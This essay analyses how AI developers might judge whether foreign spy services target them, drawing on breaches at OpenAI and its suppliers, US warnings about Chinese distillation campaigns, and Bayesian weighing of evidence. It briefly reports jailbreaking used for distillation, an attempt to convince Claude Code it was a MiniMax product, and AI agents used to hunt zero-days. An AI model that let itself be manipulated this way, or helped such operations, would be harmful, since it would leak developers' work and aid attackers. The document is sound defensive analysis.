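Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024, and The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, also published the investigation, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article, which relies on two anonymous sources, reports that the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

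OpenAI's executives told employees about a hack at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, because they thought the hacker was a private person with no known ties to a foreign state and therefore not a threat to national security.

Some OpenAI employees disagreed about the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager who worked on the safety of future AI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the dismissal was politically motivated, but the company said his security concerns had not led to it.

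Developers also thought less was at stake then than now. In mid-2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that someone else owning her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society.

OpenAI may well have been right about the hacker, but "no known ties" to a government depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked. i-Soon's business shows that a private hacker can steal information first and find a government buyer later. The FBI might have recognised the hacker's methods from other cases, whereas OpenAI had mainly its own evidence. The stolen details may also have included algorithmic insights, which a thief could use without access to the models.

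The public evidence about the intrusion should barely change anyone's estimate of whether OpenAI was a priority target in 2023. It does show that an outsider could reach research discussions without reaching the models. Other developers might have checked their own forums if they had known, but they did not hear of the intrusion for at least fifteen months.

### Breaches that arrive through a supplier

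Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used the website where programmers manage their access to OpenAI's models. In November 2025 hackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). Mixpanel detected them on 8 November. It told OpenAI it was investigating, but did not hand over the affected data until the 25th. OpenAI informed the public the next day.

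The hackers had exported customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, account numbers and browser details. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that they did not obtain any chats, passwords, payment details or access keys, and that the company's own systems were untouched. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began further security reviews of its other suppliers.

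An intelligence service could use that list to see which organisations build products on OpenAI's models and whom to email there. So could any fraudster, and OpenAI warned customers to expect phishing. OpenAI did not name an attacker. The method required few resources, the stolen data had an obvious criminal use, and Mixpanel had customers in many industries, so the breach is very weak evidence of a state's interest in OpenAI. The case would be considerably stronger if there were evidence that the hackers had ignored all Mixpanel's other customers.

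A supplier that works mainly for AI developers is a more revealing target. In 2026 hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Such data could show which skills a developer wants its next model to have. The auction suggests that the thieves wanted money, since spies would normally want to keep the theft secret. But a government could have bought the data without breaking in itself.

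### A state attack that reached OpenAI by accident

Investigators attributed one 2026 supplier attack to a state. On 31 March, hackers who had hijacked a programmer's account published infected versions of Axios, a free code library downloaded about 100 million times a week. The news site Axios, which is unrelated to the library, reported in *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) that Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group. CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI* reports that Microsoft also blamed North Korean hackers, whom it calls Sapphire Sleet. CrowdStrike blamed a North Korean group that it calls Stardust Chollima. This attribution is firmer than most in this field because three large security companies agree on it.

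One of OpenAI's automated processes downloaded and ran an infected version of Axios, a developer tool. The process had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI, which a thief could have used to make malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded from the timing that the hackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway (*Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, 2026). It found no evidence that they had reached user data or intellectual property.

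The Axios hack is poor evidence that OpenAI was a priority target, even though a state-linked group ran its code inside the company's build system. The hackers did not have to choose OpenAI, and they would have published the same infected library if the company had never existed. OpenAI's build process downloaded the infected version automatically because the company had not fixed which version to use or set a waiting period for new ones. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes OpenAI as one of many organisations affected.

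In May, another poisoned library, TanStack, gave attackers deeper access to OpenAI. Malware on two employees' devices reached some of the company's internal code repositories and copied a limited number of credentials. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that these devices did not yet have the protections the company was introducing after the Axios incident. OpenAI named no state and observed that attackers increasingly target shared software "rather than any single company". How far an intruder gets often depends on the defender's protections, so it is a poor measure of the attacker's interest.

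What the intruder does after the initial infection is much better evidence of targeting. A group that infects thousands of companies at once has to choose which ones its members will pursue individually. If someone had used the stolen credentials to return to OpenAI and search for the next model's training code, OpenAI would have gone from an accidental victim to a deliberate target. OpenAI found no misuse of the credentials and no later access.

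### How little of this becomes public

OpenAI's statements on Mixpanel, Axios and TanStack all concerned incidents that exposed customers' data or required customers to update their apps. The theft of research details in 2023 did not affect customers, and the company did not disclose it publicly. If other developers also disclose only the incidents that affect customers, the public will hear about stolen email addresses much more often than about stolen research, although an intelligence service would usually prefer the research.

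Developers may also miss the most important intrusions. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, roughly where Thiergart had placed most frontier developers a year and a half earlier. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. A company at that level will catch most password spraying but may never notice a carefully used zero-day, so its logs will understate its attackers' resources and interest.

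Even so, a developer has far better evidence than any outsider. Only its security team can see that failed logins cluster on one research group, or that an intruder ignored the payroll and opened the folder on model training. The developer can also ask its suppliers whether an attacker searched for its name, preferably under a contract that requires an answer within days. Mixpanel took more than two weeks to give OpenAI the data, and until then OpenAI could not check for itself whose details the hackers had taken.

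## Government warnings and private notifications

A developer can learn from its logs what an intruder did, but almost never who ordered the intrusion or how much they were prepared to spend. A government that spies on the foreign intelligence service responsible may know both. If it intercepts an order to get one company's next model, or recruits an officer who has read it, it has more direct evidence that the company is a priority than phishing emails and failed logins can provide.

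Western governments once had inside information about the VPK, the Soviet body that ranked the technologies Moscow wanted. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, began passing thousands of secret documents on technology collection to French intelligence, which shared what it learned with Washington. An American manufacturer might never have learned from its own break-ins that Soviet ministries had asked for its product.

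Government agencies rarely tell a developer everything they know about a foreign intelligence service's interest in it. If the developer tightens its security the week after a secret order to target it, the foreign service may guess that someone has read the order. The agency may therefore delay its warning, leave out details or say nothing. How much detail the developer gets also depends on the channel.

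### How specific each channel is

Agencies write public advisories for thousands of security teams, knowing that foreign intelligence services will read them too. They can describe an attack method in detail, but they have little reason to reveal that one company is in particular danger. Public testimony to Congress is usually broader still, covering whole industries, and many witnesses are former officials who may no longer see current intelligence.

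Prosecutors have to be more specific, because an indictment must describe what somebody did to a particular victim. But an indictment comes after the fact, and Google's competitors read about Linwei Ding's copying 22 months after he began.

A classified briefing can be recent and specific, but only people with a security clearance may hear it, and they may struggle to act on it. A head of security who learns that a foreign intelligence service wants the company's next model may be unable to tell his engineers why he wants their servers off the network. An agency can avoid this problem by notifying the company privately. An investigator calls or visits and says only what to look for, without revealing the secret source.

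### The White House memo of April 2026

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments a memo on distillation. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists it as NSTM-4. Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of leading American models, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Asia Times quotes him as describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and the use of jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

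The memo identified a method, a country and a sector. Its concerns were largely commercial and political, and involved things a company could do without help from an intelligence service. Kratsios accepted that distilled models do not fully match the originals, but he worried that foreign companies could sell products that seemed comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he also feared these companies would strip out security protocols and the mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

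Anthropic and OpenAI already knew about the campaigns. OpenAI had written to Congress ten weeks before the memo, and Anthropic had published an account two months before it. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls the memo the first major American response to the companies' complaints. If some of the government's information came from those complaints, a developer that treated the memo as independent confirmation of its own logs would be counting the same evidence twice.

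The memo was probably more useful to developers that had not yet looked for distillation. The Next Web reported that it also committed the government to sharing intelligence about foreign campaigns with American AI companies. That commitment could eventually matter more than the accusation, because the government could give companies warnings that it would not publish.

### The July hearing

In June, President Trump signed a memorandum directing military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft and to adopt AI faster, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The memorandum showed that the American government considered the models worth protecting, but not that it knew a foreign service had targeted any of them.

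Witnesses before the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July spoke more directly about spies. The hearing marked 25 years since the 11 September attacks and also covered drones, cyberattacks and foreign influence. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, on how the Ministry of State Security would choose its targets: "you're looking at frontier model companies".

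Cilluffo was probably right, but he was reasoning from what the ministry ought to want, and he named no developer or operation. The same argument would make every frontier developer a target, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether it ranks above the others.

A start-up can go from obscure to strategically important within months. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, uses the term "counterintelligence threshold" for the moment when foreign intelligence services have every reason to want a company's technology. He told the same committee that the US government has no systematic way of noticing when a company crosses this threshold. Officials too often find out because the company wins a defence contract, happens to meet the right person in government, suffers an intrusion or discovers an insider.

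A company becomes strategically important because of what it owns, regardless of what any foreign service has done so far. An official who calls a developer to say its work has become strategically important may have intelligence about an operation, or may only have read about its latest model. A call prompted only by news of the model is much weaker evidence that the developer is a priority target, though either call is a good reason to review security.

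Feith's testimony also shows how warnings repeat one another. His evidence on distillation was the April memo, and his main example of an insider was Ding's conviction, half of which was overturned in August. A developer warned of the same threat by the White House, a witness and a congressional committee should check how many separate sources the warnings are based on.

Also in July, Kratsios made the year's most specific official accusation about distillation. In *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, Johnson (2026) reports his claim that Moonshot AI had covertly used Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. But Moonshot was a commercial rival, and Anthropic had publicly accused the company of distilling its models five months earlier.

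### The September advisory

The most detailed public warning of the year is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian networks, and the FBI investigates foreign spying inside the United States. The three agencies could in principle combine secret intelligence with companies' reports.

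They named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). They also listed the American models each company had used. DeepSeek's list has 12 models and Moonshot's has 18, and both include models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Claude is the only model family listed for all six companies. This is the closest any public warning came to ranking American developers, and the ranking is based on what Chinese companies wanted for training data.

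#### How good the evidence is

The agencies reported billions of tokens and millions of exchanges since late 2024, far less exact figures than the counts Anthropic published the same month. They added StepFun to the companies Anthropic had accused, which suggests they had other sources, perhaps other developers. Some details could have come from Anthropic's own logs, such as MiniMax's attempt to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. Others would have been harder to see from outside, such as the bulk purchase of premium subscriptions for teams of programmers to share.

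Some of the agencies' dates cannot be right. They say DeepSeek distilled a list of models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or merged several periods into one. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free and build on.

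These slips cast little doubt on the distillation itself, since Anthropic had traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. But they show that a document bearing the NSA's name can be less reliable in its details than a developer's own records, so a security team should not use it to date a campaign.

The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of about 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies followed that convention, they saw about a 20 to 45 percent chance that Beijing did not know. Even if Beijing knew about the campaigns, it may not have ordered them.

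#### The three recommendations

The agencies asked American developers to do three things:

- **Detect the activity.** Developers should look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, for example, or ordinary subscriptions that send requests on the scale of a large business.
- **Alter the answers.** When a developer suspects distillation, it should subtly change what its model returns, so that the data is worth less for training.
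- **Share what they find.** Model developers, cloud providers and the services that resell access should compare records, because the Chinese companies spread their requests across all of them and switch routes automatically when somebody blocks one.

The first recommendation will catch some innocent people. Toner told senators that academics commonly distil commercial models for research, and that most people in the field consider this legitimate. The second may not work for long, since the agencies reported that the Chinese companies check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures. The third is the most promising, because no developer can see requests sent to its competitors.

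All three recommendations concern customers' accounts, so a developer could follow them fully without addressing an employee with a recorder or an intruder in its network. The advisory is therefore a good reason to improve distillation defences, but not to move from SL3 to SL4.

The agencies marked the document TLP:CLEAR, a standard label that lets recipients share it without restriction. Staff at DeepSeek could read it on the same day as staff at OpenAI. The NSA therefore had to leave out anything it wanted to hide from Beijing, which would include any intercepted order naming one American company.

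### October, and the warnings side by side

In October, after Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest at OpenAI, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton warned of "foreign threats." Because he was commenting on a criminal case, the victim was clear. But he named no country, and his remark does not justify a higher estimate of OpenAI's priority as a target than the evidence in the case supports.

In a joint report on Chinese models published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended more sharing of threat information. The report is mainly about American businesses' use of cheap Chinese models, but it also finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. It has a classified annex, so Congress may know more about this than the public text shows.

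| Date in 2026 | Warning | Whose models or secrets | Who was accused | Method described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | White House memo | American frontier developers in general | Entities mainly in China | Distillation through proxy accounts |
| 21 July | House Intelligence Committee hearing | The same sector | Chinese intelligence | Espionage in general |
| July | Kratsios's accusation | Anthropic's Fable | Moonshot AI | Distillation |
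| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Listed models from four developers | Six Chinese companies | Distillation, in detail |
| October | Clayton's comment on an arrest | OpenAI | No country named | A hidden recorder |
| 20 November | Joint House report | American models in general | Chinese AI companies | Extraction of abilities |

The official accusations that name both a developer and a culprit are about distillation. Only the hearing was mainly about intelligence services, and its witnesses named no developer. An American laboratory could not have learned from reading all six whether a foreign intelligence service had made it a higher priority.

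### Warnings from allies and replies from China

Allied intelligence services have warned about Chinese espionage for years, and most of their warnings cover whole economies. *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) gives several examples. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that in 2022 it was running seven times as many China-related investigations as four years earlier. Canadian intelligence calls China its greatest counter-intelligence threat. New Zealand's intelligence service described a Chinese observatory that tried to install space-tracking equipment through a local company. Taiwan says Chinese operatives look online for soldiers in debt and offer them loans.

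MI5's figure suggests a large rise in activity, or in MI5's attention to it. But the figure is four years old and also includes political interference and military spying, so it doesn't mean that a developer in London is seven times as likely to be a target.

German prosecutors allege that a married couple posed as interpreters and car industry employees to cultivate professors of AI, computer science and aerospace. Some of the professors travelled to China to give paid "civilian" lectures, and their audiences turned out to be state arms companies. The prosecutors named no AI developer, but a security team can ask its researchers whether anyone has approached them in a similar way.

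China has rejected the American accusations. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called the April claim "pure slander". *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that, after the September advisory, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

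Beijing's denials give a developer almost no evidence about whether it ordered the theft of American models, because it would deny doing so either way. Its threat of countermeasures is a little more informative about the dispute, because it shows that Beijing expected the accusations to lead to restrictions on its companies.

### Why information reaches companies badly

Private warning channels do not seem to work well. In November, after the allegations of Chinese spying at Nvidia, military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies. But some executives said this help was often one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A company that hands over its logs and hears nothing back can't tell whether the investigators found nothing, found something secret, or never looked.

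Investigators may have good reasons to be discreet, such as trying to catch the intruder or relying on an intercept they cannot mention. But a developer that gets no answer loses the main benefit of reporting, and its executives may be slower to call the next time. OpenAI did not call the FBI after its 2023 intrusion.

Government attention has also been limited. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the July hearing that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people inside American companies. Seth Jones, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that many individual states are badly equipped to track Chinese spying. In the House Intelligence Committee's *What They Are Saying* (2025), experts blame years of ignored recommendations for critical weaknesses in American counterintelligence. The committee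 published the collection to support its own reform bill, so it had no reason to include experts who were satisfied with the existing system.

Legis1 (2026) reports that in July the FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53 percent rise in counterintelligence arrests. The increase could reflect more spying or more effort by investigators. The figures do not measure how many threatened companies received a useful warning, and investigators preparing a case for trial have less time to warn companies.

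The White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but it has not set up a counterintelligence framework equivalent to the one for quantum computing. According to Defense One, recent executive orders directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum computing research from foreign spies.

Feith proposed a government program with several levels. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would offer it a named counterintelligence contact, better threat intelligence, voluntary security assessments, and advice on insiders and foreign investors. The company would take on obligations later if it received classified information or sensitive contracts. Frontier developers would also get help vetting staff. His simplest request was that founders who face a suspicious approach know whom to call and get useful help when they call.

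Regular contact with the government would probably do more for a developer than another public advisory, but it would also make the signs harder to read. If every frontier developer had a government contact who called each month, a call would no longer be unusual, and the company would have to judge by what the contact said.

### The policy aims behind public warnings

Informing the companies at risk is only one of several reasons officials publish warnings. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the day before the April memo, which would publicly list those responsible for distillation and authorise sanctions. The think tank IAPS, in *AI Distillation Attacks*, urged the government to go further and address the link between distillation and Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Ben Buchanan, who advised the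 Biden White House on AI, used the July hearing to criticise the easing of chip export restrictions, and Feith argued for tighter ones.

Politics affects when warnings appear and what they emphasise. A cluster of statements in April may reflect a bill in committee and an approaching summit more than any change in Chinese hacking that month. This doesn't make the warnings untrue, since a person who believes that China is stealing American technology has an honest reason to want export controls.

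Diplomacy can also discourage public warnings. The White House released its memo three weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate the visit. Officials who accept that risk presumably think the problem is real. In another year, they might stay quiet until after the summit, and a developer that watched only public statements would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

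Even an accurate and timely public warning can change little. In their November report, the House committee chairmen recalled that Congress had warned in 2012 about equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. When a warning is addressed to a whole industry, each company can assume that the danger mainly concerns others.

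### Private notice to a named company

Most of these objections are much weaker when an investigator calls one developer in private. The investigator has no public audience to persuade and no bill to promote, has chosen this company over the others, and takes some risk of exposing a source by calling. If the investigator says that a foreign service has orders to get the company's next model, the developer learns what it could otherwise only infer. Such a private notice is probably the strongest single sign that a developer can receive.

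Some private notices are weak evidence that a developer is a priority target. An agency that finds a list of victims on a hacker's server may call all of them. If Murky Panda's password spraying reached 340 organisations, a call to one of them would identify a specific victim but give little indication of its priority. The private warning that OpenAI received in 2024 about SweetSpecter's emails is similarly weak evidence, since nothing published suggests that its source knew how much anyone wanted OpenAI's secrets.

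The developer should ask the investigator whether his agency learned of an order to target the company or only of an attack, whether other companies received the same warning, and whether the information is from this month or last year. He may refuse to answer, but even a partial answer helps. Learning that no other company was warned is more useful than receiving a long technical annex that went to forty companies.

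An investigator can also be wrong. Intercepts are often fragmentary, agents exaggerate to please the people who pay them, and a foreign officer may boast of a target his superiors never approved. Still, a warning that names the developer is unlikely unless something has happened. The developer can test it by searching its records for the project, people or supplier the investigator mentioned.

Silence from the government is much harder to interpret than a warning. The government may not have seen the order to target the company, may be protecting how it learned of the order, or may not know whom at the company to contact. A developer can fix the last problem at little expense by getting security clearances for a few of its security staff and giving the FBI a phone number that is answered day and night.

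## How much the signs prove, alone and together

A developer may have a few odd emails, a general warning from Washington and an engineer who behaved strangely. None of these signs would be conclusive alone. To judge how strong the evidence is, the developer has to estimate how often each sign would appear if no intelligence service were very interested in the company. It can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to turn those estimates into a probability that it is a priority target.

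### Four signs and Bayes' rule

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. When a sign appears, the developer multiplies its odds by the sign's likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the developer is a priority target ÷ chance of the sign if it is not)

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

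Suppose a developer starts with an estimated 20 percent chance that it is a priority target, then sees four signs in a year. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has published data good enough to measure them.

| Sign | Yearly chance if a priority target | Yearly chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.25 | 20% |
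| Phishing of selected staff | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Sector-wide warning | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 38% |
| Private notification naming the developer | 25% | 5% | 5 | 3 | 75% |
| Insider whose sponsor is unknown | 10% | 5% | 2 | 6 | 86% |

The notification matters most, although in this example three quarters of priority targets would go a year without one. Selected phishing is much more common among priority targets, but it is also common among the others, so it is weaker evidence.

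A sector-wide warning deserves a ratio close to one, even when it sounds alarming. The September advisory described distillation tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*), but every American developer could read the same words. The insider sign gets a ratio of only 2 because a developer may know what an employee did without knowing for whom, as with the recorder at OpenAI. Proof of a foreign sponsor would justify a much higher ratio.

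The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. With the same four signs, a developer that began at 5 percent would end at 56 percent, and one that began at 50 percent would end at 96 percent. One reasonable way to choose a starting probability is to estimate what share of frontier developers are priority targets. If about one in five are, and nothing sets this developer apart, it should start at 20 percent. If it starts higher because it has just released an unusually good model, it should not also count a call from an official who has merely read about the model, since that would count the release twice.

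### When two signs come from one event

Multiplying the ratios works only if each sign adds new evidence. If the investigator was calling about the same phishing campaign that the developer had already recorded, the developer would be counting that campaign twice. The simplest correction is to drop one factor of 2, which lowers the odds from 6:1 to 3:1 and the probability from 86 to 75 percent.

Even that estimate may be too high. The ratio of 5 allows that the investigator may know something the developer could not, such as an order to steal its next model. If he has only seen the emails, as may have happened with the private warning about SweetSpecter, his call provides almost no further evidence that the company is a priority. The emails and the call should then be given a combined factor of 2, which would make the final probability about 55 percent.

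News coverage can cause the same mistake. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a news agency's account of a New York Times investigation, cites Linwei Ding's conviction for economic espionage but omits the conviction's later reversal. Feith's testimony had already used the same conviction.

Multiplication can also understate the evidence. If the phishing, the insider's questions and the notification all concerned one unreleased model, that match would be evidence too. The developer should be a little careful, because a company with twenty projects has many opportunities to find a match by chance.

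A team also has to count the signs that did not appear. If it multiplies in only the alarming events, its estimate can only rise. If the developer in the example had also watched for five other signs and seen none, with a ratio of 0.9 for each absence, its probability would fall from 86 to 78 percent.

### More attacks or better detection

Suppose a developer expects to find two deliberate phishing campaigns a quarter and finds six in one quarter. If campaigns arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k campaigns as e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!, where λ is the average number per quarter. For an average of 2, the chance of six or more is about 1.7 percent, so it looks as if somebody has increased their efforts.

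But perhaps the developer has installed a better filter and hired more analysts, and now notices twice as many of the campaigns aimed at it. It should then expect to find four a quarter even if the attackers have changed nothing, and the chance of finding six or more is about 21 percent.

If the attackers had doubled their efforts and detection had stayed the same, the expected number would also be four and the chance 21 percent. The developer therefore can't use the count to tell which explanation is right. It can tell by checking how many of the six campaigns its old tools would have caught. If the answer is two, the quarter was normal. If it is five, the attackers have probably become busier, since the old tools would catch five or more in only about 5 percent of normal quarters.

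Chance alone would also produce a quarter this bad about once every 15 years at a single developer, or about once every three years across five developers. Real campaigns tend to come in bursts, so such quarters would probably be more frequent.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious software flaws, saw a similar jump in zero-days. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, counted 58 that attackers had used that year, up from 25 in 2020. The number of people and organisations reporting them doubled from 10 to 20. Software makers found 17 in their own products, up from 5 in 2020. Another 12 probably became public only because Apple and Google's Android team had begun to label flaws that attackers were already using. Stone thought attackers' interest had been growing steadily, but attributed most of the increase to better detection and disclosure.

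AI developers are hiring counterintelligence staff, whose job is to find spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment data. Anthropic hired 9 people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. If it had no such staff before 2024 and nobody left, its team grew from 23 to 56 in less than a year. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026.

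According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), OpenAI advertised in early 2024 for an internal risk investigator with three years' experience. The company now wants a senior investigator with eight years' experience and an American security clearance to piece together evidence from logs, access records and interviews. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

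A team twice the size won't necessarily notice twice as much, because new investigators need time to learn what is normal at the company, and some will also work on other threats. Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, describes an Anthropic job advertisement for an intelligence specialist whose subjects include terrorism, crime and activism as well as states that target AI companies. Still, if Anthropic reports many more suspected spies in 2027, the first thing to check is how much of the increase comes from having more investigators.

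The hiring alone is weak evidence of a threat. Anthropic may have privately learned something alarming, but it was also growing quickly and preparing to sell shares to the public, and either would be a reason to hire more security staff.

Counts of approaches to employees are just as hard to interpret. IANS reports that a member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or flirtation to get close to someone, had nearly doubled in a year. In one case, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym, claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and the company later told him that she was most likely a spy. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their staff new advice in 2026, including advice to avoid strangers at industry events. Employees who have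 read such advice are more likely to report a friendly stranger, so reports could rise even if the number of spies did not.

Reports and incidents can even move in opposite directions. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at American defence contractors, received about 32,000 reports of suspicious contacts one year and just over 22,000 the next. Over the same period, the number of incidents in which it identified foreigners seeking sensitive information rose from about 2,700 to 2,900. Contractors may have stopped reporting trivial contacts, or the agency may have changed how it classified them. Someone who saw only one of the two figures might well misjudge the trend.

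### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is a priority target, and its security team has a 30 percent chance of noticing a priority operation in a given year. Assuming no false alarms, the chance that the team sees nothing that year is 70 percent if the developer is a priority target and 100 percent if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.7, so after a year in which the team sees nothing, the odds that the developer is a target fall from 1 to 0.7, and the probability falls only to about 41 percent.

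If the developer had a 90 percent chance of noticing, the same quiet year would lower the probability to 9 percent. Better detection therefore makes a developer's records more alarming when there is something to find, and it makes a quiet year more reassuring.

Several quiet years are better evidence than one, but the years are not independent. If the team missed a spy in the first year because nobody checks contractors' laptops, it will probably miss him in the fourth. Four quiet years would lower the probability from 50 to 19 percent if each year brought an independent 30 percent chance of noticing, so the real drop is smaller. The chance of noticing is also likely to be lowest against the most capable services, which a priority target has most reason to fear.

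In 2024 some developers were hardly looking for such signs. Gladstone AI, a company that advises American government agencies, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers for an investigation coordinated with the State Department. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that employees worked on laptops in nearby cafés and that people ran experiments on AI models without proper supervision. They also described a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no models resembling his laboratory's had appeared in China.

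The official was relying on very weak evidence, because a government that stole a model could run it in secret, and one that stole research methods could use them to train models that looked quite different. If one theft in ten led to a recognisable public copy, finding no copy would lower a 50 percent probability of theft only to 47 percent.

The story is not strong evidence either. The official spoke to an AI worker, an insider relayed the conversation to Gladstone, and Gladstone told the newspaper. Gladstone did not name the laboratory, to protect its sources. It also advises the government on AI risks, so it had some interest in finding them. Its later study, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), still judged frontier developers' security far from adequate against attacks that a hostile state had made a priority. Developers have hired many more investigators since those interviews,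 but they cannot now observe what they missed then, so a clean record from 2024 proves very little.

Silence in developers' threat reports is also becoming less informative. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) points out that the companies behind Chinese models do not report how criminals and spies misuse them. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, saw attacks by Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double after the groups began using DeepSeek and other open-source models for reconnaissance and malware. If such groups stop using Claude or Gemini, they will disappear from Anthropic's and Google's reports even while they attack more organisations.

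A developer can estimate its chance of noticing an operation by paying specialists to imitate one without telling the security team. Huxiu reports that people testing one of Anthropic's third-party systems for weaknesses reached meeting minutes and pay information within 12 hours. Such a test shows how easily an attacker can get in. To learn how strongly a year without signs suggests that there was no operation, the developer would also need to record whether anybody noticed the test.

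### Whether a sophisticated attack still points to a state

Investigators used to treat a skilful attack as a clue that a government was behind it, because few others could afford to hire the people it required. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that this no longer works, because a lone criminal with AI agents can run an operation that resembles a state's. It said the two now differ mainly in "intent".

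One of its examples is GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations. The group set AI agents to search for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates. In another case, a single French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics.

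As an illustration, suppose that before AI agents, 40 percent of priority targets and 4 percent of other developers would find an attacker using a zero-day against them in a given year. The likelihood ratio was 10. If the figures are now 60 and 30 percent, the ratio is 2. Priority targets see the sign more often than before, but it is much weaker evidence because other developers now often see it too.

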